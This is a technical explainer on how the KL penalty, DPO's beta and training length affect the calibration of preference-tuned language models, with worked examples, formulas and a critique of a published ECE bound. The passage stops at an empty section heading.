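# How the KL penalty, DPO's β and training length affect the calibration of language models

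## Calibration, preference tuning and drift from the reference model

A large language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one, and these probabilities can also serve as a measure of its confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are right. Models are usually well calibrated after pre-training, the first phase in which they learn to predict ordinary text, but are usually overconfident after developers tune them on human preferences. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had become less calibrated during post-training, and most later work on the problem starts from that observation.

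How much calibration a model loses should depend on how far tuning moves it from its starting point, how strongly the training objective keeps it near that point, and how long training runs. The developer chooses only the last two, which are separate settings that together determine the distance.

### Calibration and how to measure it

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: if a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

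$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

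Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Take a model that answers 100 questions, with its answers falling into three bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.155, and most of it comes from the answers with the highest confidence. Because the formula takes absolute values, an underconfident model could have the same ECE. ECE also doesn't measure how accurate a model is. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model that puts 25% on each option of every four-option question has an ECE of zero and gets a quarter of the questions right.

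*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both ECE and the number of confident errors, meaning wrong answers given a probability of at least 0.95. It compares five base models (pre-trained only) with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, ECE rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the tuned version, and confident errors rose from 38 to 596. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%. If confidence had not changed, this fall would have added roughly 0.10 to ECE, so some of the rise in ECE reflects the tuned model being wrong more often. The rise in confident errors is harder to explain by lower accuracy, because they increased almost sixteenfold while wrong answers overall increased by about a fifth.

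Some of this overconfidence comes from the chat format around each question and would appear without any change in the weights. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting from three tuned models, the models made fewer confident errors, but still 4.1 to 13.7 times as many as the base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes part of the overconfidence to format, citing evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

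### Which probability a study measures

Studies extract the confidence figure in several ways, and a result on one of them need not hold on another.

For multiple-choice questions the usual figure is the probability of the option letter. Xiao and colleagues take the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token and rescale them to sum to one:

$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi_\theta(j' \mid x)}$$

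where $\pi_\theta(j \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $j$ after question $x$. One token holds the whole answer, which makes this convenient, but it only works for exam-style questions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, use option letters in one test and single tokens in two more: the next token at a random place in ordinary text, and the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. The first token stands in for the full name because a model that gets it right will usually complete the rest.

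Huang and colleagues score the whole answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.405 and the geometric mean is its cube root, 0.74. This keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. But the geometric mean is not the probability of any event, so even a model with exactly correct token probabilities could have some ECE under this scoring. Comparing the ECE of a base model and its tuned version is safer than interpreting the absolute value.

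Token probabilities are also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid this problem by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning. They use the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. On this measure, nearly all the base models they tested, from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The same models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. A change of prompt can therefore cause underconfidence, the opposite of the error that preference tuning usually causes.

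*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures the calibration of a different probability, that one response is better than another. The test data are pairs of responses with a human label for the better one, and the model is counted as right when it agrees with the label. A rise in ECE on this test shows that the model's preferences fit the labels less well than its probabilities imply, but it does not establish that the model has become overconfident about facts. A model can also state its confidence in words when asked, and the stated number may not match any of the computed ones.

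### From pre-training to preference tuning

Pre-training gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated, because it minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is right 60% of the time on the questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence to 60% on just those questions would reduce the loss. With two possible answers, the average loss on them would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. They conjecture that pre-training makes such easy improvements, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

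Post-training follows pre-training and usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, with the same next-token loss as pre-training. Preference tuning then trains it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt tasks such as maths problems, using a deterministic rule-based verifier in place of a learned reward (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this order for two open pipelines, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and the OLMo 3 developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the same order for both the reasoning and chat versions.

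The cross-entropy argument applies to SFT, at least on data like the training data. It neither predicts nor rules out calibration after preference tuning or RLVR. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and then preference tuning, and found that only the last was badly miscalibrated. Zhu and colleagues found instead that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of LLaMA-7B and that later preference tuning left it roughly unchanged. The studies differ in model, tuning method and the probability they measure, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

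The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from which preference tuning starts. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the strong, general model from the previous training stage, normally the SFT model. Distance from the reference model therefore does not reflect any calibration lost during SFT. A model could finish preference tuning with no drift and still be worse calibrated than the base model.

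### The KL penalty

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model's output distribution from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses drawn from the tuned model, of a log ratio:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Drift is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The drift is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$ nats. If the tuned model gave the first answer a probability of 1, the drift would be 0.51 nats. These values are the same whether the first answer is right or wrong. For longer responses, the log ratios add up token by token,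 so 0.5 nats per token becomes 100 nats over a 200-token response. Some published figures are per token and others are per response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method of preference tuning, first fits a reward model to the human comparisons. It assumes that the probability of response $y_1$ beating $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to solve

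$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The objective is to maximise the average reward on the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$, minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model in nats. Ten nats of drift subtract one point of reward at $\beta = 0.1$ and a tenth of a point at $\beta = 0.01$. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling both $\beta$ and every reward leaves the best model unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the usual reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: it keeps the model where the reward model is still accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers. RLVR uses the same loop with a different source of reward and has its own practices for regularisation, as Lambert notes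 in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective above has a known optimum, and that one can use it to write the reward in terms of the language model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons with a single loss. For any response $y$ to a prompt, let $s(y)$ be the log-probability that the model in training gives to $y$, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives to it. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the implicit margin is

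$$\Delta = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

which is how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than of the rejected one. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

DPO has no separate KL term, and $\beta$ instead multiplies the margin $\Delta$. Training starts at $\Delta = 0$, where $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, the modeled probability that the preferred response wins, is one half. For this probability to reach 90%, $\beta\Delta$ must reach 2.2, which takes a margin of 22 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 4.4 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore requires larger changes in the model's probabilities to express the same strength of preference.

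Values of $\beta$ are not comparable across versions of the DPO loss. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) sets $\beta$ to 5, while Wang and colleagues use 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The loss in *Fixing It in Post* divides log-probabilities by response length, which shrinks the margins, so a $\beta$ of 5 there does not constrain the model fifty times as strongly as a $\beta$ of 0.1 does in the plain loss. Even in the plain loss, $\beta$ equals the RLHF penalty coefficient only if the annotators' choices have a noise scale of one. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) gives the general value of $\beta$ as the coefficient divided by that scale.

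The DPO loss, including $\beta$, does not take correctness into account. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) contrasts DPO, which fits the probability that one response is preferred to another, with SFT, which fits the probability of the output itself. DPO can also push the model's relative probability for the preferred response, $\pi(y_w)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$, above the share of people who prefer it, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter regardless of whether it is correct.

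### A setting and an outcome

A developer picks $\beta$ before training and measures drift afterwards. The KL budget is the amount of drift that a run is allowed or ends up with. Training length covers the number of steps (updates to the weights), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the learning rate (the size of each step), which together determine how far the model gets towards the optimum that $\beta$ defines.

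Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of the same course, gives the usual interpretation that a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its reference and a small one lets it move further away. He adds that the dataset and $\beta$ determine DPO's final KL distance. This is a fair description of where training converges, but an actual run may stop well before that point.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at four values of $\beta$, holding the learning rate fixed. Drift peaked at 0.83 nats per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and was 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. The model hardly moved at the smallest value, 0.0005, where the usual reading of $\beta$ predicts the most drift. This is because the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. It equals $-\beta/2$ at the start of training, so a tenfold cut in $\beta$ also makes the first steps ten times smaller.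 The run at 0.002 overtook the one at 0.01 only after the third epoch, so stopping earlier would have reversed their ranking.

These values of $\beta$ are ten to two hundred times smaller than the common 0.1, and Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent. Most developers use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the steps and hide much of the effect unless $\beta$ is very small. In ordinary DPO runs, a larger $\beta$ probably reduces drift, but by how much also depends on the learning rate and the stopping point. If an experiment varies $\beta$ and reports only calibration, readers therefore can't tell how far the model drifted.

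Lambert notes that some reinforcement learning runs adjust the KL penalty during training. If the aim is to hold drift near a target, the target is fixed instead of $\beta$, and $\beta$ varies to meet it.

The training loss doesn't show how far a model has drifted, because it depends on $\beta$ and the margin $\Delta$ only through their product. A margin of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 100 at $\beta = 0.01$ give the same loss. Kruzhilov found runs that had nearly identical loss curves but differed several-fold in KL divergence from the reference model.

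## How β sets the sharpness of the fully trained model

For a given reward and reference model, exactly one distribution over answers is optimal under the KL-penalised objective, and it can be written as a short formula. The formula describes a model trained to convergence, provided the model is flexible enough to represent that distribution. It shows whether changing β raises or lowers confidence, and by how much.

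### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

Lambert derives the formula in a few steps. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Drift is an average over the model's own responses, so the reward and the penalty fit under the same average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation. Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the log ratio:

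$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all answers. Dividing the denominator by its sum, $Z$, makes it a proper distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is

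$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and rescale so that everything sums to one. $Z$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

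Training shifts the log-odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ by their reward difference divided by β. In DPO, this shift is the implicit margin Δ, and it equals the raters' log-odds of preferring $a$ to $b$ divided by β, as long as the training pairs reflect the actual share of raters who prefer each answer.

Take a group of questions with two possible answers. The reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 on each of them, and A is right on 60% of them, so the reference model is calibrated. The reward favours A by 0.2 throughout. The odds on A start at 1.5, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.2/\beta}$:

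| β | Odds multiplied by | Confidence in A | Accuracy | Gap | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Accuracy stays at 60% because A remains the model's top answer. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the shift in log-odds but adds only 0.07 to the gap between confidence and accuracy, because confidence is already near its maximum at β = 0.1. For the same reason, comparing β = 0.1 with β = 0.01 in this example would show almost no effect on ECE, even though the shift in log-odds is exactly proportional to 1/β.

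If the reward instead favoured B by 0.2, the model at β = 0.1 would switch to B with a confidence of 0.83 and be right 40% of the time. At β = 1 it would stay with A at a confidence of 0.55, which is slightly underconfident. A reward unrelated to correctness can therefore make the model either overconfident or underconfident when β is large, but a small β makes it highly confident in whichever answer the reward favours.

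A small reward difference is enough to produce a confident error. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.60 passes 0.95 when its reward is about 2.5β higher than the other answer's. At β = 0.1 the difference is 0.25, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to 56% of raters preferring that answer.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) show in *Style-Debiased DPO* that drift at the optimum is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. This limit holds because the optimum must score at least as well as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. In the example, the limit is 0.63 nats at β = 0.1, where the actual drift is 0.26 nats. The limit is not very informative when β is small. At β = 0.05 it is 1.55 nats, which is more than any two-answer model could drift from a starting probability of 0.60.

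### Preference collapse

The log-odds rule also explains preference collapse, a term that Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and the reference model is indifferent between them. Under Bradley–Terry the reward difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. At β = 1 the log-odds shift by 0.85 and the model gives A a probability of 70%, matching the raters' share. At β = 0.1 the log-odds shift by 8.5 and the probability rises to 99.98%.

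Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the same result as a power. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Typical reported values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, so the target of ordinary training is the raters' shares raised to a power between 10 and 100, then rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. β = 1 is special here only because a Bradley–Terry reward is measured in log-odds.

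The penalty rules out total collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every answer a non-zero probability whenever the reference model does, and concludes that regularisation prevents mode collapse. The theorem supports this only in the sense that no such probability falls to zero. The optimum could still give a minority answer a probability of one in a million, or a wrong answer a probability of 99.9999%.

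In the main text of their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reference model rather than to a small β. At β = 1, the tuned odds are the reference odds times the raters' odds. If the reference model gives B 99% and 70% of raters prefer A, the tuned model still gives B about 98%. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's relative preference was often close to 0 or 1. They suspect that much of this is due to length, because each token lowers a response's probability, so two responses of different lengths end up with very different probabilities. Option letters are single tokens, so length cannot create this imbalance on multiple-choice questions, and a small β is the more likely cause there.

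According to the same paper's appendix, reward models often overfit their training comparisons, so their reward differences may be on the wrong scale, and dividing by β may bring them closer to the raters' true preferences. The experiments used β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but they also divided the reward by β when computing the preferences that the model was supposed to match. These target preferences therefore changed with β, so the experiments do not isolate its effect on sharpness.

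Switching to a forward KL penalty slows the collapse onto one answer but does not reliably prevent it. This penalty averages over the reference model's responses instead of the tuned model's, which should discourage the tuned model from abandoning any answer that the reference model gives. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows, however, that the number of distinct answers that survive depends mainly on β and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under the forward penalty and proves that a large enough reward difference relative to β still puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. In the worked example, its formula gives a confidence of 0.85 at β = 0.1 and 0.91 at β = 0.05, compared with 0.92 and 0.99 under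 the usual penalty. The collapse is considerably slower because the losing answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially in 1/β, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is still 0.25 or more.

### From preferences to multiple-choice answers

Raters compare whole responses to chat prompts, but most calibration studies test the probabilities a model gives to the option letters of exam questions, which the raters never saw. Xiao and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on restoring calibration that the collapse spreads first from the training pairs to unseen pairs of responses, and then to the option letters.

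They show that four models tuned with DPO or RLHF are overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with ECE between 0.14 and 0.20. They assume that the effect of training on preferences spreads to the answer letters, which would explain this result, but they do not derive this assumption or test it separately. They would need to show that training in effect gives one letter a higher reward than the others, because the log-odds rule implies that confidence in a letter rises only in that case. If all the letters had equal rewards, their relative probabilities would be the same as in the reference model at any β.

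The effect of a small β also depends on which letters tuning rewards. If tuning gave large rewards to random letters, dividing by a small β would produce high confidence in those letters, and accuracy would fall towards 25%. The four models answer 43% to 63% of the questions correctly, so this has not happened on a large scale. To produce overconfidence while keeping most of the accuracy, tuning must mostly reward the letter to which the model already gave the highest probability.

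### When tuning acts like a lower temperature

Raters may supply such a reward without knowing it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer typical text, meaning text that a language model finds probable, and model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is and $c$ is the weight on typicality. (They also include a noise term.) Putting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

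$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the answers tie on true quality, the last factor cancels, and the optimum is the reference model at a lower temperature. The temperature, $T$, divides all log-probabilities before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. Here $T = \beta/(\beta + c)$, so a smaller β lowers the temperature and makes the model's distribution sharper.

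Zhang and colleagues estimated $c$ from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more probable response tended to be rated more helpful, and the estimate of $c$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. At β = 0.1, a $c$ of 0.57 would multiply every log-odds by 6.7 and turn a confidence of 0.60 into 0.94. For option letters, this calculation is only illustrative, because the estimate of $c$ comes from per-token averages over long responses and depends on the rating scale.

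If training acts like a lower temperature, it multiplies all log-odds by the same number, so one temperature correction should undo it on every question. A fixed reward difference instead adds the same amount to all log-odds, which no single temperature can undo. In the worked example at β = 0.1, restoring the group that started at 0.60 takes a temperature of 5.9, while a second group that started at 0.90 and received the same reward difference would need 1.9.

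A test from 2022 fits the temperature account well: a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF-tuned model on three different evaluations. Xiao and colleagues ran a later test on their four models. They fitted a temperature for each model on questions from three exam-style datasets, then measured ECE on held-out questions from the same datasets and on a fourth dataset, ARC-Challenge:

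| Model | Same datasets, before | After | ARC-Challenge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

A single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE on the datasets it was fitted to. On ARC-Challenge, the reduction ranged from 12% for Olmo 2 to 74% for Vicuna. Uniform sharpening therefore seems to account for around half of the calibration error in these models. The rest could come from reward differences that vary between questions or from miscalibration from before preference tuning, and the test cannot separate the two.

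Slocum and colleagues changed the temperature during training. A KL penalty does two jobs with one coefficient: it rewards spread-out answers (high entropy) and it rewards answers that the reference model finds probable. They gave the first job its own weight, α, which makes the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β recovers DPO. A larger α gives the DPO optimum at a temperature of α/β. Mistral-7B was trained for one epoch at β = 0.1 with several values of α, then tested on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Plain DPO had a higher ECE than the supervised model it started from. Raising α brought ECE below that of the starting model, with accuracy about the same as under DPO. This is better evidence than a correction fitted after training, because raising α changes the sharpness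 of the training target without changing β or the data. Raising β instead would pull the model back towards the reference and weaken the effect of the preferences.

The temperature account needs a qualification for answers longer than one token, because the optimum sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, whereas the usual temperature setting sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a first token X leads to two possible responses with probability 0.3 each, and a first token Y leads to one response with probability 0.4. Raising the whole-response probabilities to the fourth power gives Y a 61% share, but raising the first-token probabilities to the fourth power gives X an 84% share. *Scalable Power Sampling* shows that token-level sharpening can approximate whole-response sharpening only with an extra factor for how good the possible continuations are. A temperature correction that works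 on option letters may therefore fail on written answers. Slocum and colleagues also found that token-level temperatures just above 1 quickly made DPO models less fluent.

### Rewards that track correctness

A strong reward does not always harm calibration. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in RLVR, then at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds on the right answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. In the earlier questions, where the reference model gives A a probability of 0.60, the trained model's confidence in the right answer exceeds 0.999 whether that answer is A or B. The model is calibrated because it is almost certain and always right.

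This only works if the model can tell the questions where A is right from the questions where B is right. If it can't, it has to give A the same probability on all of them. Choosing A then earns an average reward of 0.6, and choosing B earns 0.4. The difference of 0.2 equals the reward in the worked example, so the optimum at β = 0.1 is again a confidence of 0.92 with an accuracy of 60%. On questions the model can't tell apart, an error-free checker therefore produces as much overconfidence as a rater with a mild bias towards A.

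Without a penalty, the best policy is to put all the probability on A, because average reward rises linearly with the probability of the better bet. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. On the unresolved questions, that would give calibrated probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

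Human preferences can also track correctness closely enough to justify a small β. If 70% of raters prefer the right answer on every question and the reference model is indifferent, then β = 1 gives a badly underconfident model, with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 100%. Lowering β to 0.1 nearly corrects this. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF preference dataset, and that where the disagreement is random error, sharpening works like a majority vote. A model that matches the raters' shares is calibrated only if the share who prefer an answer equals its chance of being right.

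A model's calibration on a test depends on whether the learned reward tracks correctness on that test's questions. Preference data about chat responses does little to ensure this for exam questions. Xiao and colleagues used cross-entropy to train their four overconfident models further on the correct answer letters for 3,000 exam questions. ECE on held-out questions from the same datasets fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, and for every model it was lower than with a fitted temperature. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points.

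## Whether small drift guarantees small calibration loss

The closed-form optimum describes a model only once training has converged. A developer who stops earlier can still measure drift, and would like a guarantee that a model close to a well-calibrated reference is itself well calibrated. Wang and colleagues published such a guarantee. For KL divergence, it limits how far the ECE of two models can differ:

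$$\text{ECE}(\pi_\theta) - \text{ECE}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[2\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)}\right]$$

The average is over questions $x$. Wang and colleagues conclude that if the base model has a small ECE, a small divergence suggests that the tuned model is similarly well calibrated. As stated, the inequality is false, because a tiny drift can change ECE by almost half. Some weaker guarantees hold, but they apply to drift on the tested answers, which developers rarely report.

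### How much the theorem would guarantee

Even a correct version of this inequality would be too loose for most training runs. ECE lies between 0 and 1, so a limit of 1 or more is empty, and $2\sqrt{2K}$ reaches 1 when the drift $K$ is 1/8 of a nat. Raising one answer of a two-answer question from 0.60 to 0.83 already takes that much. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives A a probability of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, the theorem compares with the actual rise in ECE as follows:

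| β | Drift (nats) | Theorem's limit on the rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.39 |

At β = 1, the limit is about four times the actual rise in ECE. At the two smaller values of β, which are closer to those normally used, the limit is too loose to rule out any ECE.

### Where the proof goes wrong

On a set of questions with two possible answers, a reference model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 is right half the time at a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE is 0. If the probabilities on each question then shift by 0.01 towards the right answer, the drift is 0.0002 nats (about 2ε² for a small shift ε), and the theorem limits the rise in ECE to 0.04. But the model's top answer is now right every time at a confidence of 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49.

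Wang and colleagues define ECE for an answer sampled from the model, while most studies use the top answer. The ECE here is still 0.49 with sampled answers, because those with a confidence of 0.51 are always right and those with a confidence of 0.49 are always wrong.

The example also works without the tie at 0.5. Suppose the reference model gives A 0.60 on every question, and training moves this to 0.61 where A is right and 0.59 where A is wrong. A is still always the top answer, so accuracy stays at 60%, and the drift is again 0.0002 nats. ECE rises from 0 to 0.47, because the answers at 0.61 are now always right and the answers at 0.59 are always wrong.

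The mistake is in the first line of the proof. ECE pools all answers with the same confidence, finds the share of them that are right, and only then takes the absolute gap. The proof instead takes an absolute gap on each question and averages afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\mathbb{P}(Y = y \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big|\right]$$

The proof treats this per-question error as equal to ECE, but the per-question error is larger than ECE whenever overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. In the first test case, the reference model has a per-question error of 0.5 because it gives a probability of 0.5 to answers that are certainly right or certainly wrong. The shift lowers this error to 0.49, and that change of 0.01 is well within the theorem's limit of 0.04.

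The remaining steps are sound for per-question error. They use the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Wang and colleagues show that per-question error changes by at most four times this distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to $\sqrt{K/2}$, so the error changes by at most $2\sqrt{2K}$.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) separates two kinds of calibration that the proof does not distinguish. Calibration is pointwise if the reported confidence equals the true chance of success on each task. It is distributional if, across all tasks with the same reported confidence, the average chance of success equals that confidence. ECE measures only distributional calibration. An agent that reports its average success rate on every task has perfect distributional calibration, even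 though its reports carry no information about any particular task.

A weaker version of the theorem holds. ECE never exceeds per-question error, so the tuned model's ECE is at most the reference model's per-question error plus $2\sqrt{2K}$. On factual questions, however, a reference model has a small per-question error only if it is nearly certain of the right answer on almost every question. In the 0.60 example, the reference model's per-question error is 0.48, so the limit at β = 1 rises from 0.19 to 0.67.

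Another repair is to add an assumption about the direction of the drift. Suppose that training leaves the top answers unchanged and that, among questions with the same initial confidence, the change in confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. A group of answers that started at 0.60 may split into subgroups at 0.58 and 0.65, but each subgroup is still 60% right, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is no larger than the change in its confidence. Under these assumptions, ECE can rise by at most the average total variation distance, which is a quarter of Wang and colleagues' limit.

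Both test cases break this assumption because every shift in them depends on which answer is right. Real tuning probably breaks it to some extent too, since rewards that favour right answers would have a similar effect. A researcher with probabilities from both the reference model and the tuned model can check this by taking questions with similar confidence under the reference model and comparing accuracy where confidence rose with accuracy where it fell.

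### Why ECE jumps

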